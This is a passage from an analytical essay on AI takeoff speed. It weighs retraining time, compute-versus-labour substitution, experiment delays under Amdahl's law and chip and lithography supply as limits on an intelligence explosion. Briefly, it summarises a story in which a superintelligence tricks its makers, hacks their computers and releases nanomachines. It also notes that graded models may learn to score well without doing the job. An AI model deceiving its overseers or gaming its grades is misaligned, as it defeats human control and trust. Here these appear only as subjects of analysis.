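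By Ord's theorem, the infinity in this table is possible only if training time shrinks to zero, which it won't. In the spreadsheet, the working AI also improves a little every day during training, whereas a real model trained from scratch is of little use until late in its run. Both simplifications make the scenario end too soon. Correcting them would probably lengthen its last few months, but wouldn't return progress to its old pace. Davidson's argument is fairly convincing as long as a laboratory can trade efficiency for speed. He concedes that retraining could slow an explosion much more if the laboratory can't spread the training over enough chips.

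*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* argues for a much longer delay. Language models may soon reason 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people, but on this view they gain deep new skills only when someone trains the next model. However fast an AI researcher thinks, it may be unable to solve an unfamiliar problem until the next model arrives with the necessary skill, weeks or months later. Replacing human staff would then do little to shorten the round, since most of the waiting is for chips to finish their calculations. The post builds a 20-year scenario on this premise, as an upper bound on the delay.

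A company could get round the problem by training smaller models, which takes less time. According to the post, though, even today's largest models are probably slightly too small to learn to automate AI research, and the models expected to succeed, those of 2028 to 2031, will be larger still. Models may need to be that large at first, but the size needed falls as algorithms become more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a 100-day training run that is only just good enough would take 33 days a year later and 11 days the year after, on the same chips. The company would have to give up some further progress to get this speed, but if it had automated researchers it would have a strong reason to do so, because shorter runs would let it test and use their discoveries sooner.

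According to the post, hardware designed to make a model answer quickly doesn't reduce the number of operations needed to train it. Such hardware could shorten the long attempts in reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate its words one after another, but the company would have to buy enough of it.

The most direct way around retraining would be for models to keep learning while they work. They already do this in a limited way, by reading a manual for the task at hand or leaving notes for later copies of themselves. Forethought lists better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model among the gains that need no retraining, and says they might make a very fast takeoff possible. But having notes on a task isn't the same as being skilled at it, just as someone who has read about chess openings doesn't play like someone who has practised them for years. A fixed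 model with steadily improving notes should run into the same limits as Ord's agent with its steadily improving scaffold.

A model that could turn each day's work into lasting skill, and share it with all its copies, would cut the generation time from months to perhaps a day. The slow-learning argument depends on nobody inventing such a method, and the post accepts that someone could at any time. If the discovery has to come from models that still learn slowly, it may take many rounds of training. But it may need only one good idea, and the chips to use it would already be there.

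## Can more thinking make up for too few computers?

Even a laboratory that could retrain its models overnight would have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, because nobody can reliably predict this from theory. If a company replaced a thousand human researchers with a million AI ones but bought no more hardware, a thousand times as many researchers would share the same machines, and most of them would spend their time waiting to test their ideas.

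Tom Davidson presents this objection and then argues against it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A sceptic can accept that clever researchers would get more out of each experiment and still argue that progress on a fixed stock of chips would eventually slow down. There is a limit to how well anyone can plan an experiment, and ideas keep getting harder to find, so each advance takes more experiments than the last.

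### Where the computing goes

AI companies already use far more computing for research than for the training runs that produce their finished models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running models. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and similar work. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter.

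Two Chinese companies have since published figures in their stock-market filings. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at about 12% of that spending for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, compared with just under 10% for OpenAI. Research probably takes a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because chips stand idle more often during experiments, while staff fix errors or wait for the next run.

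AIs that do research also need chips to think, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it between thinking and testing. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI agents' work a day, at the prices it charges customers. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000 a day, or about $1.75 million over 250 working days.

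Extra thinking might be able to replace some experiments, even though companies spend heavily on them. Companies may run wasteful experiments because computing is cheaper than the time of the few people who could plan better ones. Their spending therefore doesn't show how easily thinking can replace computing, which is what matters here.

### A formula for partial substitutes

Economists have a standard formula for this, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Davidson applies it to AI research with equal weights on the two inputs:

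*Y* = [½ *K*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½ *L*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute and *L* is research labour, whether human or AI. All three start at 1. ρ (rho) measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. If ρ is a very large negative number, *Y* is the smaller of the two inputs, and adding researchers does not speed up progress without extra chips.

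Whenever ρ is negative, there is a ceiling. As labour grows without limit, *L*<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks to zero, and with compute fixed at 1 the formula leaves

*Y* = (½)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

At ρ = −1 the ceiling is 2, so an unlimited supply of researchers would only double the pace of progress. At ρ = −0.2 it is 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32. The table shows how the pace rises toward the ceiling.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
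|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

The best and worst rows differ by less than a factor of two with ten times the labour, but by a factor of 500 with a million times the labour. Most of the dispute about compute bottlenecks is about this one number. According to Davidson, estimates from the rest of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI had used a figure for US manufacturing, equivalent to −0.4, to argue that a software explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold.

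In an earlier example, a fixed human staff needed 25 years to make software a thousand times as efficient. The ceilings imply that unlimited AI labour would cut this to about 12 years at ρ = −1, four and a half years at −0.4 and nine months at −0.2. A millionfold gain, or twenty doublings, would take the human staff about 820 years, which unlimited AI labour would cut to roughly 410, 145 and 26 years for the same values of ρ. So even with a tight bottleneck, a thousandfold gain would take much less than a lifetime, but a millionfold gain could take longer than a lifetime unless the stock of chips grew.

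### Opposite answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute computing for researchers by looking at how the companies responded to prices. If companies buy much more computing per researcher when researchers become expensive relative to computing, the two are probably easy to swap. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

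They report their results as the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). A σ above 1 means there is no ceiling, and a σ below 1 means there is one. Treating research compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58. They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, meaning experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. The estimate fell to −0.10. σ can't be negative in this formula, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour adds nothing.

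A hypothetical example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose that wages double, the price of computing falls to a tenth of what it was, and each researcher ends up with 100 times as much computing. Labour is now 20 times as expensive relative to computing, and computing per researcher has grown by much more than that, so the two look like good substitutes. But suppose that the largest models have also grown 100-fold, so that a near-frontier experiment needs 100 times as much computing. Each researcher can then run only as many of these experiments as before, and each one costs ten times as much. Experiments have become five times as expensive relative to labour, yet companies haven't cut back on them, which suggests that they can't do without them.

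Adding the size of the largest models to the analysis reversed the result. It should have made little difference if raw compute were the right input, so the reversal counts against the optimistic version. But the pessimistic version has worse data. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The optimistic figure is also sensitive to how they calculated the price of compute. A different method gave a σ of 0.89, which corresponds to a ρ of −0.12 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of about 300.

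Whitfill and Wu conclude that the answer depends on which experiments research requires. If progress requires near-frontier experiments, compute may still limit it after AI has taken over the thinking. In their model, an explosion with σ below 1 would require ideas to get easier to find as knowledge grew, and then a fixed human staff could also set one off. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, a software explosion is much more plausible. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

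### Davidson's replies

Davidson's reply about the size of experiments begins with a point he and Eth had made before, that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for finished models. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This doesn't help if only near-frontier experiments count, because the largest models keep growing more capable too. But Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade. So the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell a great deal, yet algorithms kept improving.

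This is good evidence against the most rigid kind of bottleneck. It is weaker evidence that progress would continue if the stock of chips stopped growing, because over the same decade the number of researchers rose quickly and ordinary experiments became much larger. Small experiments may also miss the best ideas. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), reports that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate.

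Choosing better experiments is a more promising way to make up for too few computers. A very able researcher might think of better ideas, design more informative tests and stop failing runs early. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they are about the effect of better researchers. Estimates from factories measure the effect of more workers, and an intelligence explosion would also produce cleverer and faster ones.

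Current AI systems don't yet have this skill to the degree that the reply requires. *MLS-Bench* (2026) includes a test on five language-model training tasks. In the standard version, an agent gets three full training runs. In the other version, it can divide the compute from the first two runs among experiments of any size. The agents generally did worse in the second version, despite the extra freedom. They struggled to choose informative experiments and to draw conclusions that held at larger scale. The test covers agents from early 2026, while Davidson's argument concerns researchers better than any human, so the results show how far those agents were from that level but not whether AI can reach it.

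Davidson has good reason to doubt that estimates from other industries transfer to AI. Those estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. In the formula above, doubling labour raises output by 33% if ρ is −1 and by 41% if ρ is 0. Messy economic data can easily hide a difference that small, yet adding labour alone can at most double output if ρ is −1 and can raise it without limit if ρ is 0. Estimates over longer periods also tend to put ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms eventually find new ways of working that make better use of whatever is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

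But if we reject the factory estimates, we still don't know the right number. Davidson's own range of −0.2 to 0 rests largely on his judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a maximum speed-up below ten is implausible and one below 30 is somewhat implausible. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum. He also thinks the choice within his range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, although in the table the two ends already differ by a factor of three when labour has grown 1,000-fold.

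He gives a 10–40% chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines this as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year, with no new hardware. Someone who thinks this unlikely could still expect much of the same rise within a decade.

### Trying it out

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing statistics. They propose instead to give groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers. They also want to measure how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. However, a test at frontier scale costs as much as a frontier training run.

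Their own calculation shows that compute can matter a lot even without a ceiling. At ρ = 0, the elasticity of research output with respect to each input equals that input's share of spending, if companies spend efficiently. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two-thirds, which leaves one-third for labour. If AI multiplies only the labour, the returns to research are a third of what they would otherwise be. That brings all of their central estimates for AI software below 1, the threshold for an explosion. Eth and Davidson had only halved their estimates to allow for a fixed supply of chips. Giving compute a weight of two-thirds would also lower Davidson's ceilings, for example from 32 to less than eight at ρ = −0.2.

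More recent modelling hasn't settled this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found a software explosion in 49% of simulations. For an explosion to happen in this model, AI has to take over more kinds of research task and also do each one with less compute, and the second is usually harder. But the model counts only the chips that run AI researchers and deliberately leaves out those needed for experiments, so 49% is too high if experiments are a serious constraint.

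In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues were still asking laboratories to run a trial that randomises the amounts of labour and compute. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Researchers have begun small-scale work with agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that when the same agent and model repeated a task, runs that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. But compute use was not assigned at random, so the correlation may arise partly because agents continue for longer when their search is going well. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment that removes this problem by letting experimenters change only the agent's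 budget. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments when limited to 40 hours on a single H100 chip.

Forty hours on one chip is very little computing compared with a large training run. At the low end of Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 H100 chips for 90 days, over two million times as much. An agent could become excellent at using 40 hours on one chip without learning which ideas work in a run of that size.

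### Improvements that only pay at scale

The difference in size matters because the most valuable algorithms of the past decade seem to have helped large models far more than small ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the source of a widely used estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find where this gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues replaced the newer parts of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more computation it needed to do equally well (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Most of the changes had each reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together had reduced it by a factor of about eight.

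Gundlach and colleagues then compared models of different sizes. Today's language models use a design called the transformer, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of accuracy, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. If the trend continues up to the training budgets of 2023, the advantage grows to about 350-fold, after adjusting for how developers of the time scaled their models. Dividing computation better between larger models and more training text gave another 3.7-fold gain. Measured in orders of magnitude, these two changes make up 88% of the gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

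Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a very long way, since their largest models had only 29 million adjustable numbers. They also ran no experiments on training data, and their history stops in 2023, before models that reason at length. The 2024 study had considered whether the benefits of new algorithms grow with scale in this way and found the effect negligible. But it relied on statistics from published models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues trained their own under controlled conditions, which is better evidence at the sizes they tested.

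If they are right, a laboratory that saves chips by running small experiments could discard an idea as important as the transformer because it looks like a minor improvement. They detected the transformer's growing advantage by training small models of several sizes and tracking how the gap changed. Testing new ideas the same way could partly solve the problem, as long as the trend at small sizes continues at large ones.

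A harder problem is that a laboratory may find a better algorithm and be unable to benefit from it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model. The usual assumption is that capability *C* equals algorithmic quality *A* times training compute *T*. They replace it with

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. Suppose *T* is 100. Raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the company doesn't have the compute to use the better algorithm. If *T* then doubles to 200, capability jumps to 40,000. Under this rule, a million automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would produce a burst of progress and then a pile of designs for computers that nobody owns.

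Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful reading of the same evidence. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have much more compute every year and had little reason to look for other kinds. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a strong incentive to look for algorithms that made better use of the chips they had, and the past record may be a poor guide to how many they would find.

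This is plausible for the leading companies, but many academics have never had large computers, so they had good reason to look for methods that suit small ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a very small scale, about 10<sup>16</sup> operations, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a thousandfold gain would take about 25 years.

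## What can an AI learn only by acting in the world and waiting?

Experiments that run on computers go faster with more chips, but many other experiments can't go faster than the process they study. In January 2020 the drug company Moderna finalised the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. US regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, so an AI that designed it in one second would have saved only two days.

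Some of this waiting is physical. Human cells in a dish take about a day to divide, and the standard test of whether a chemical causes cancer in rats takes two years. A company that wants to sell a new medicine generally needs 12 months of data on how well it keeps in storage. People and institutions also add delays. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to complete a standard review of a new drug in ten months, and companies usually test a change to a website for at least a week, because customers behave differently at weekends.

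With other tasks, nobody can tell for months whether the work was good. A manager may need six months to find out whether a new employee was the right choice. An AI could make 10,000 such choices at once and learn from all of them half a year later. But if it has to apply those lessons before making the next batch, ten rounds of learning take five years. This delay is what Ord calls generation time, except that the task sets it here, rather than the length of a training run.

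### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If *w* is the share of the time that nothing can shorten, and the rest goes *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *s*)

If 95% of the work runs 100 times as fast, the whole runs 1 / (0.05 + 0.0095), or about 17 times as fast. Running that 95% a thousand times as fast only raises the overall speedup to just under 20. As *s* grows, the overall speedup approaches 1/*w*. The last column of the table applies this limit to a research programme that would take people 80 years.

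| Share of time spent waiting | Gain if the rest runs 100 times as fast | Ceiling | 80 years of work, at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 | 40 years |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 | 8 years |
| 5% | 17 | 20 | 4 years |
| 1% | 50 | 100 | 10 months |

A small amount of unavoidable waiting is enough to rule out 80 years of progress in a week. It is a much weaker argument against 80 years of progress in a decade, which requires waiting to take up no more than an eighth of the original 80 years.

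The law also assumes that the job stays the same, but researchers can often change it. Moderna's main trial enrolled about 30,000 people and then waited for enough of them to catch Covid. Twice as many participants would have produced the same number of infections in about half the time. But extra participants could not have shortened the four weeks between the two doses, or the roughly two months of safety follow-up that regulators wanted after the second.

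When each result determines what to try next, running trials in parallel can still save time, but the number of trials rises steeply. Suppose a designer faces 20 yes-or-no choices, and each needs a one-month test that depends on the answers so far. Done in sequence, the tests take 20 months. If the designer instead runs all 31 tests that might come up in the next five steps each month, the work takes four months and 124 tests. Finishing in one month would take more than a million tests.

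Better ideas can also make a trial smaller. To show reliably that a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 55%, researchers need about 1,600 patients in each group. If the drug raises the rate to 90%, about 20 in each group are enough. Sometimes a quick measurement can also replace a slow one. Doctors can judge an HIV drug by the amount of virus in the blood after a few months, without waiting to see who dies. This works only because earlier researchers followed patients for years and found that the amount of virus predicted survival.

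### Thinking against experiment

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, he argues that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations don't fully avoid the problem, because someone has to check them against the real process, which runs at its own pace.

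Kelly tells readers not to worry in their lifetimes about the Singularity, his word for runaway progress driven by self-improving AI. His argument doesn't support this, because the experiments he describes take days, months or years, and he expects AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly. He shows that a cure for ageing won't arrive the day after the first superhuman AI, but not that it would take longer than 80 years.

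The scenario Kelly mocks begins with an AI that solves protein folding in a few hours. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most proteins with impressive accuracy, without doing any laboratory work. But it learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over five decades. Kelly was right that the data had to come from experiments, but he may have underestimated how much an AI could still learn from existing data.

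François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued more broadly in a 2017 essay that intelligence is always part of a larger system of body, tools, culture and problems. He concluded that improving the brain alone can't raise intelligence indefinitely, just as a factory can't raise its output only by running the conveyor belt faster. In the interview transcript *François Chollet*, he accepts that self-improvement is real but says it typically doesn't explode, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

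In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but says it may need three days' worth rather than three decades'. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, surpassed everything people had learned about the game after three days of playing against itself. He also argues that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy didn't stop growing when it ran short of some input.

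His point about quantity is good, and Chollet's essay gives no figure for how much experience an AI would need. The Go example is less helpful because the rules of Go fit in a short program, so every simulated game is a real game of Go. Nobody knows all the rules that govern a liver, so a simulated liver may not behave like a real one.

Yudkowsky also thinks that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology, progress might be 50 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, that means faster thinking would speed up all but about 2% of the work. He also guesses that computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up today's research by at most a factor of five. If the true factor were close to five, computing would take up about 80% of research time, and faster thinking alone could speed up research by no more than a factor of 1.25. In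 that case, progress could be 50 times as fast only if researchers changed how they work, and Yudkowsky does expect them to run smaller, quicker experiments. The unsettled question about compute bottlenecks is whether such experiments are good enough.

### How much can a mind get out of a little data?

Yudkowsky's strongest statement of the opposing view is a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*. Stars begin to flicker at a rate of one bit a second, and a civilisation full of Einsteins receives about four million bits over a month and a half. Its people work out that the bits form a picture of a world with different physics. A second picture comes ten years later, and more follow. Eventually they understand the senders well enough to trick them, break into their computers and have someone mix the vials that start a chain of nanomachines. For the slow-thinking aliens, three days have passed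 since they first spoke to humanity.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

Considering a hypothesis is easier than finding out whether it's true. Einstein published general relativity in 1915, and astronomers had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to test his prediction about how far the Sun bends starlight. But the theory immediately explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. A better thinker might have found the theory decades earlier from the same measurements.

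The story itself contains evidence for Kelly's side. After the first picture, the civilisation spends ten years on two rival theories and runs one of them on its largest computers. The first 128 bits of the second picture, two minutes of data, are enough to show that this theory is wrong. The people had plenty of intelligence, but they could not have got that data by thinking.

Real demonstrations have been less impressive than the story. In the online discussion *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, commenters considered a program whose makers had told it to look for conservation laws, knowing this would help. One commenter, apparently Yudkowsky himself, called the program "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed that it doesn't support his claim.

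Statistics also limits how much any observer, however intelligent, can learn from a given number of results. An observer who sees only the results needs thousands of flips to tell whether a bent coin lands heads 73% of the time or 72%. When intelligence reduces the number of experiments needed, it is often because the observer finds something better to measure. A cleverer observer might examine the coin's shape or film its spin, and so need far fewer flips.

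### Amodei's estimate for biology

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a position between these two in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he says that more pilots don't help an air force much if it has run out of planes. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive page based on the essay, lists his five limits: the time that experiments take, the need for new data, the complexity of some systems, constraints from people, and the laws of physics.

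Even so, Amodei expects AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. By Amdahl's law, that tenfold speed-up means about 10% of the work can't go any faster. The AI he has in mind works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeats this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, along with the warning that the physical world may not respond as quickly.

Dario Amodei doubts that much greater intelligence would remove the need for experiments. In an interview quoted in the online post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he questions whether a "Machine God" would be much more effective at problems in biology than 100 million geniuses, because "at some level, you just have to try things". A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that it's hard to be confident that no bottleneck can be bypassed.

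The tenfold figure is an informed guess, and a biologist could defend threefold or thirtyfold. But Amodei takes experiments as seriously as Kelly does and still estimates a century of biological progress in a decade. That progress would take longer than a lifetime only if waiting filled at least four-fifths of the century and better measurements, smaller trials and parallel tests could not shorten the wait.

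### Narrow skill and broad ability

AI learns fastest on tasks a computer can grade, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Tests can show within seconds whether a program runs correctly, and a proof checker can do the same for a mathematical proof. No such checker exists for a business plan, a friendship or a programme of medical research. Developers can have people or another model grade the answers, but the trained model may then learn to get high grades without doing the job well.

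Cunningham and colleagues build this difference into their model of self-improvement. They divide AI capability into a narrow part, which helps improve algorithms, and a broad part, which matters for the rest of the economy. Better algorithms improve both, but only the narrow part feeds back into research. AI research could therefore accelerate while broad ability did not.

For algorithms, self-sustaining acceleration still requires a total feedback strength (1 + λ − β in Jones's equation) greater than 1. For broad ability there is an extra term:

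feedback strength + change in pass-through > 1

Pass-through is the percentage gain in broad ability from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency. The extra term is the elasticity of pass-through. It is negative if each doubling of efficiency raises broad ability by a smaller percentage than the one before.

In the earlier accelerating case, the feedback strength was 1.1. Suppose each doubling of efficiency also reduces pass-through by 13%, which adds a term of −0.2 and brings the sum to 0.9. After ten doublings, or about 30 months, people inside the laboratory would see efficiency growing twice as fast as it was at the start, while people outside would see broad ability growing only half as fast.

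Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it in software, games and mathematics, and perhaps in areas such as computational chemistry, while messier fields lag behind. They deliberately simplify by drawing a sharp line between narrow and broad acceleration. A narrow system might, for instance, discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while it works, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

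### Is algorithmic progress really progress in data?

A shortage of the right data could lower pass-through. Internet text contains a lot about how to write code but much less about what happened after someone made a difficult decision. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". On this view, much of the gain people credit to clever methods came from cleaner training text and expensive collections of worked examples and practice tasks.

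If Millidge is right, automated researchers need a continuing supply of better data as well as better mathematics, and some sources of data run out. Cunningham and colleagues regard filtering pretraining text as a one-time gain, since a company can remove the bad text only once. They are more hopeful about data for later training, because AI may be able to produce it. For example, AI systems could help design simulated environments for reinforcement learning, which developers are only beginning to learn how to build well.

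*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study behind the 22,000-fold estimate, argues instead that most new algorithms let models learn more from the same data, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If a model learns as much from one page as its predecessor learned from two, it can learn twice as much from the same library, and data need not become a bottleneck. Neither side has the figures to settle this, because there are hardly any public estimates of what AI companies spend on data.

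In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that human data is running out as a source of progress and that AI agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more, with a proof checker verifying its work.

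AlphaProof, though, could do all its learning on a computer. Silver and Sutton also imagine agents that help someone sleep better or learn a language, with the person's health or exam results as the measure of success. Those agents would have plenty of new data, but it would arrive only as fast as people sleep or learn. A company could get around Amdahl's law by collecting data from millions of users in parallel, but it would still have to wait for them to take the exam.

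Automated laboratories can also run many experiments at once, but an AI using one still has to wait for each round's results before it can plan the next. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells in only six rounds of experiments, and had cut the cost of making the protein by 40%.

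### Does AI research need the world?

Most AI research takes place inside computers. A researcher can test a new optimiser without growing cells, recruiting patients or asking a regulator. Apart from the time needed to make chips and build data centres, researchers wait mainly for training runs and computer experiments. Kelly's argument therefore applies only weakly to the software loop, and Chollet's applies mainly through the loop's need for compute.

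The exceptions matter more as the goal gets broader. A company can measure how well a model predicts text within minutes, but it needs weeks of use to learn whether people find the model helpful, and perhaps a year to learn whether the model can run a year-long project. The company could skip some of the longer tests if skill on short tasks reliably carried over to long ones. Researchers don't yet know how much it carries over, and they would need to test models on some long tasks to find out.

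Suppose that waiting for the world takes up 2% of the time needed to make AI better at AI research, but 20% of the time needed to make it a good manager or medical scientist. Even if everything else became instant, progress could speed up at most 50-fold in the first case and fivefold in the second. At those limits, sixteen years of progress at the old pace would take about four months in the first case and a little over three years in the second. The two percentages are only illustrative, but the gap between them would have to be far larger for the broader kind of progress to take longer than a lifetime.

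## How fast can chips, power and factories grow, and where must growth stop?

The software loop assumes a fixed stock of chips, but the real stock is growing very fast. Epoch AI measures it in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A newer chip that can do twice as many 8-bit calculations a second counts as two. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the world's stock had tripled during the year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates such figures from company accounts and press reports, with a margin of error of about 1.5-fold either way.

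The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and better chips let a dollar buy about 30% more computing each year. Together that gives 1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2 times as much new computing each year. Actual growth has been slightly faster than that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means a doubling every nine months. In 2023, in the rush after ChatGPT's release, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

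The stock of chips would keep growing for a while even if sales levelled off. After many years of 2.5-fold annual growth, chips sold in the latest year make up 60% of the stock. If sales then stayed flat and no chips wore out, the stock would grow by 60% in the next year and 37.5% in the year after, and it would be seven times as large after ten years.

The leading AI companies' computing power has been growing faster than the world total, with OpenAI's roughly quadrupling each year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so they can still take a larger share. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies start with a combined 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year, while the world total triples. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they can grow only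 about as fast as the industry. To keep them quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy.

### The machines that take longest to get

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects machines to be the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that a data centre takes less than a year to build, and that Amazon has built one in eight months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives just under two years for the largest sites, starting from empty land. A chip factory takes two to three years to build, and its tools also have long lead times.

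The hardest tool to get is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it, at a price of $300–400 million. Patel works out how many of them AI needs. Filling a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 of the most advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. Each goes through an EUV machine 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Memory and other chips bring the total to about two million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time manages about 590,000 passes a year, so

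2,000,000 / 590,000 ≈ 3.4

machines can supply one gigawatt a year. Patel rounds this to 3.5.

ASML makes about 70 of these machines a year. Patel expects it to make 80 next year and slightly more than 100 a year by the end of the decade. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300, so they would have about 700 in 2030. That is enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if none of the machines were used to make chips for phones or laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants 52 gigawatts a year by then, and Elon Musk wants 100. If Anthropic and Google each want as much as Altman, as Patel suggests, those four alone would need more than 250 gigawatts a year.

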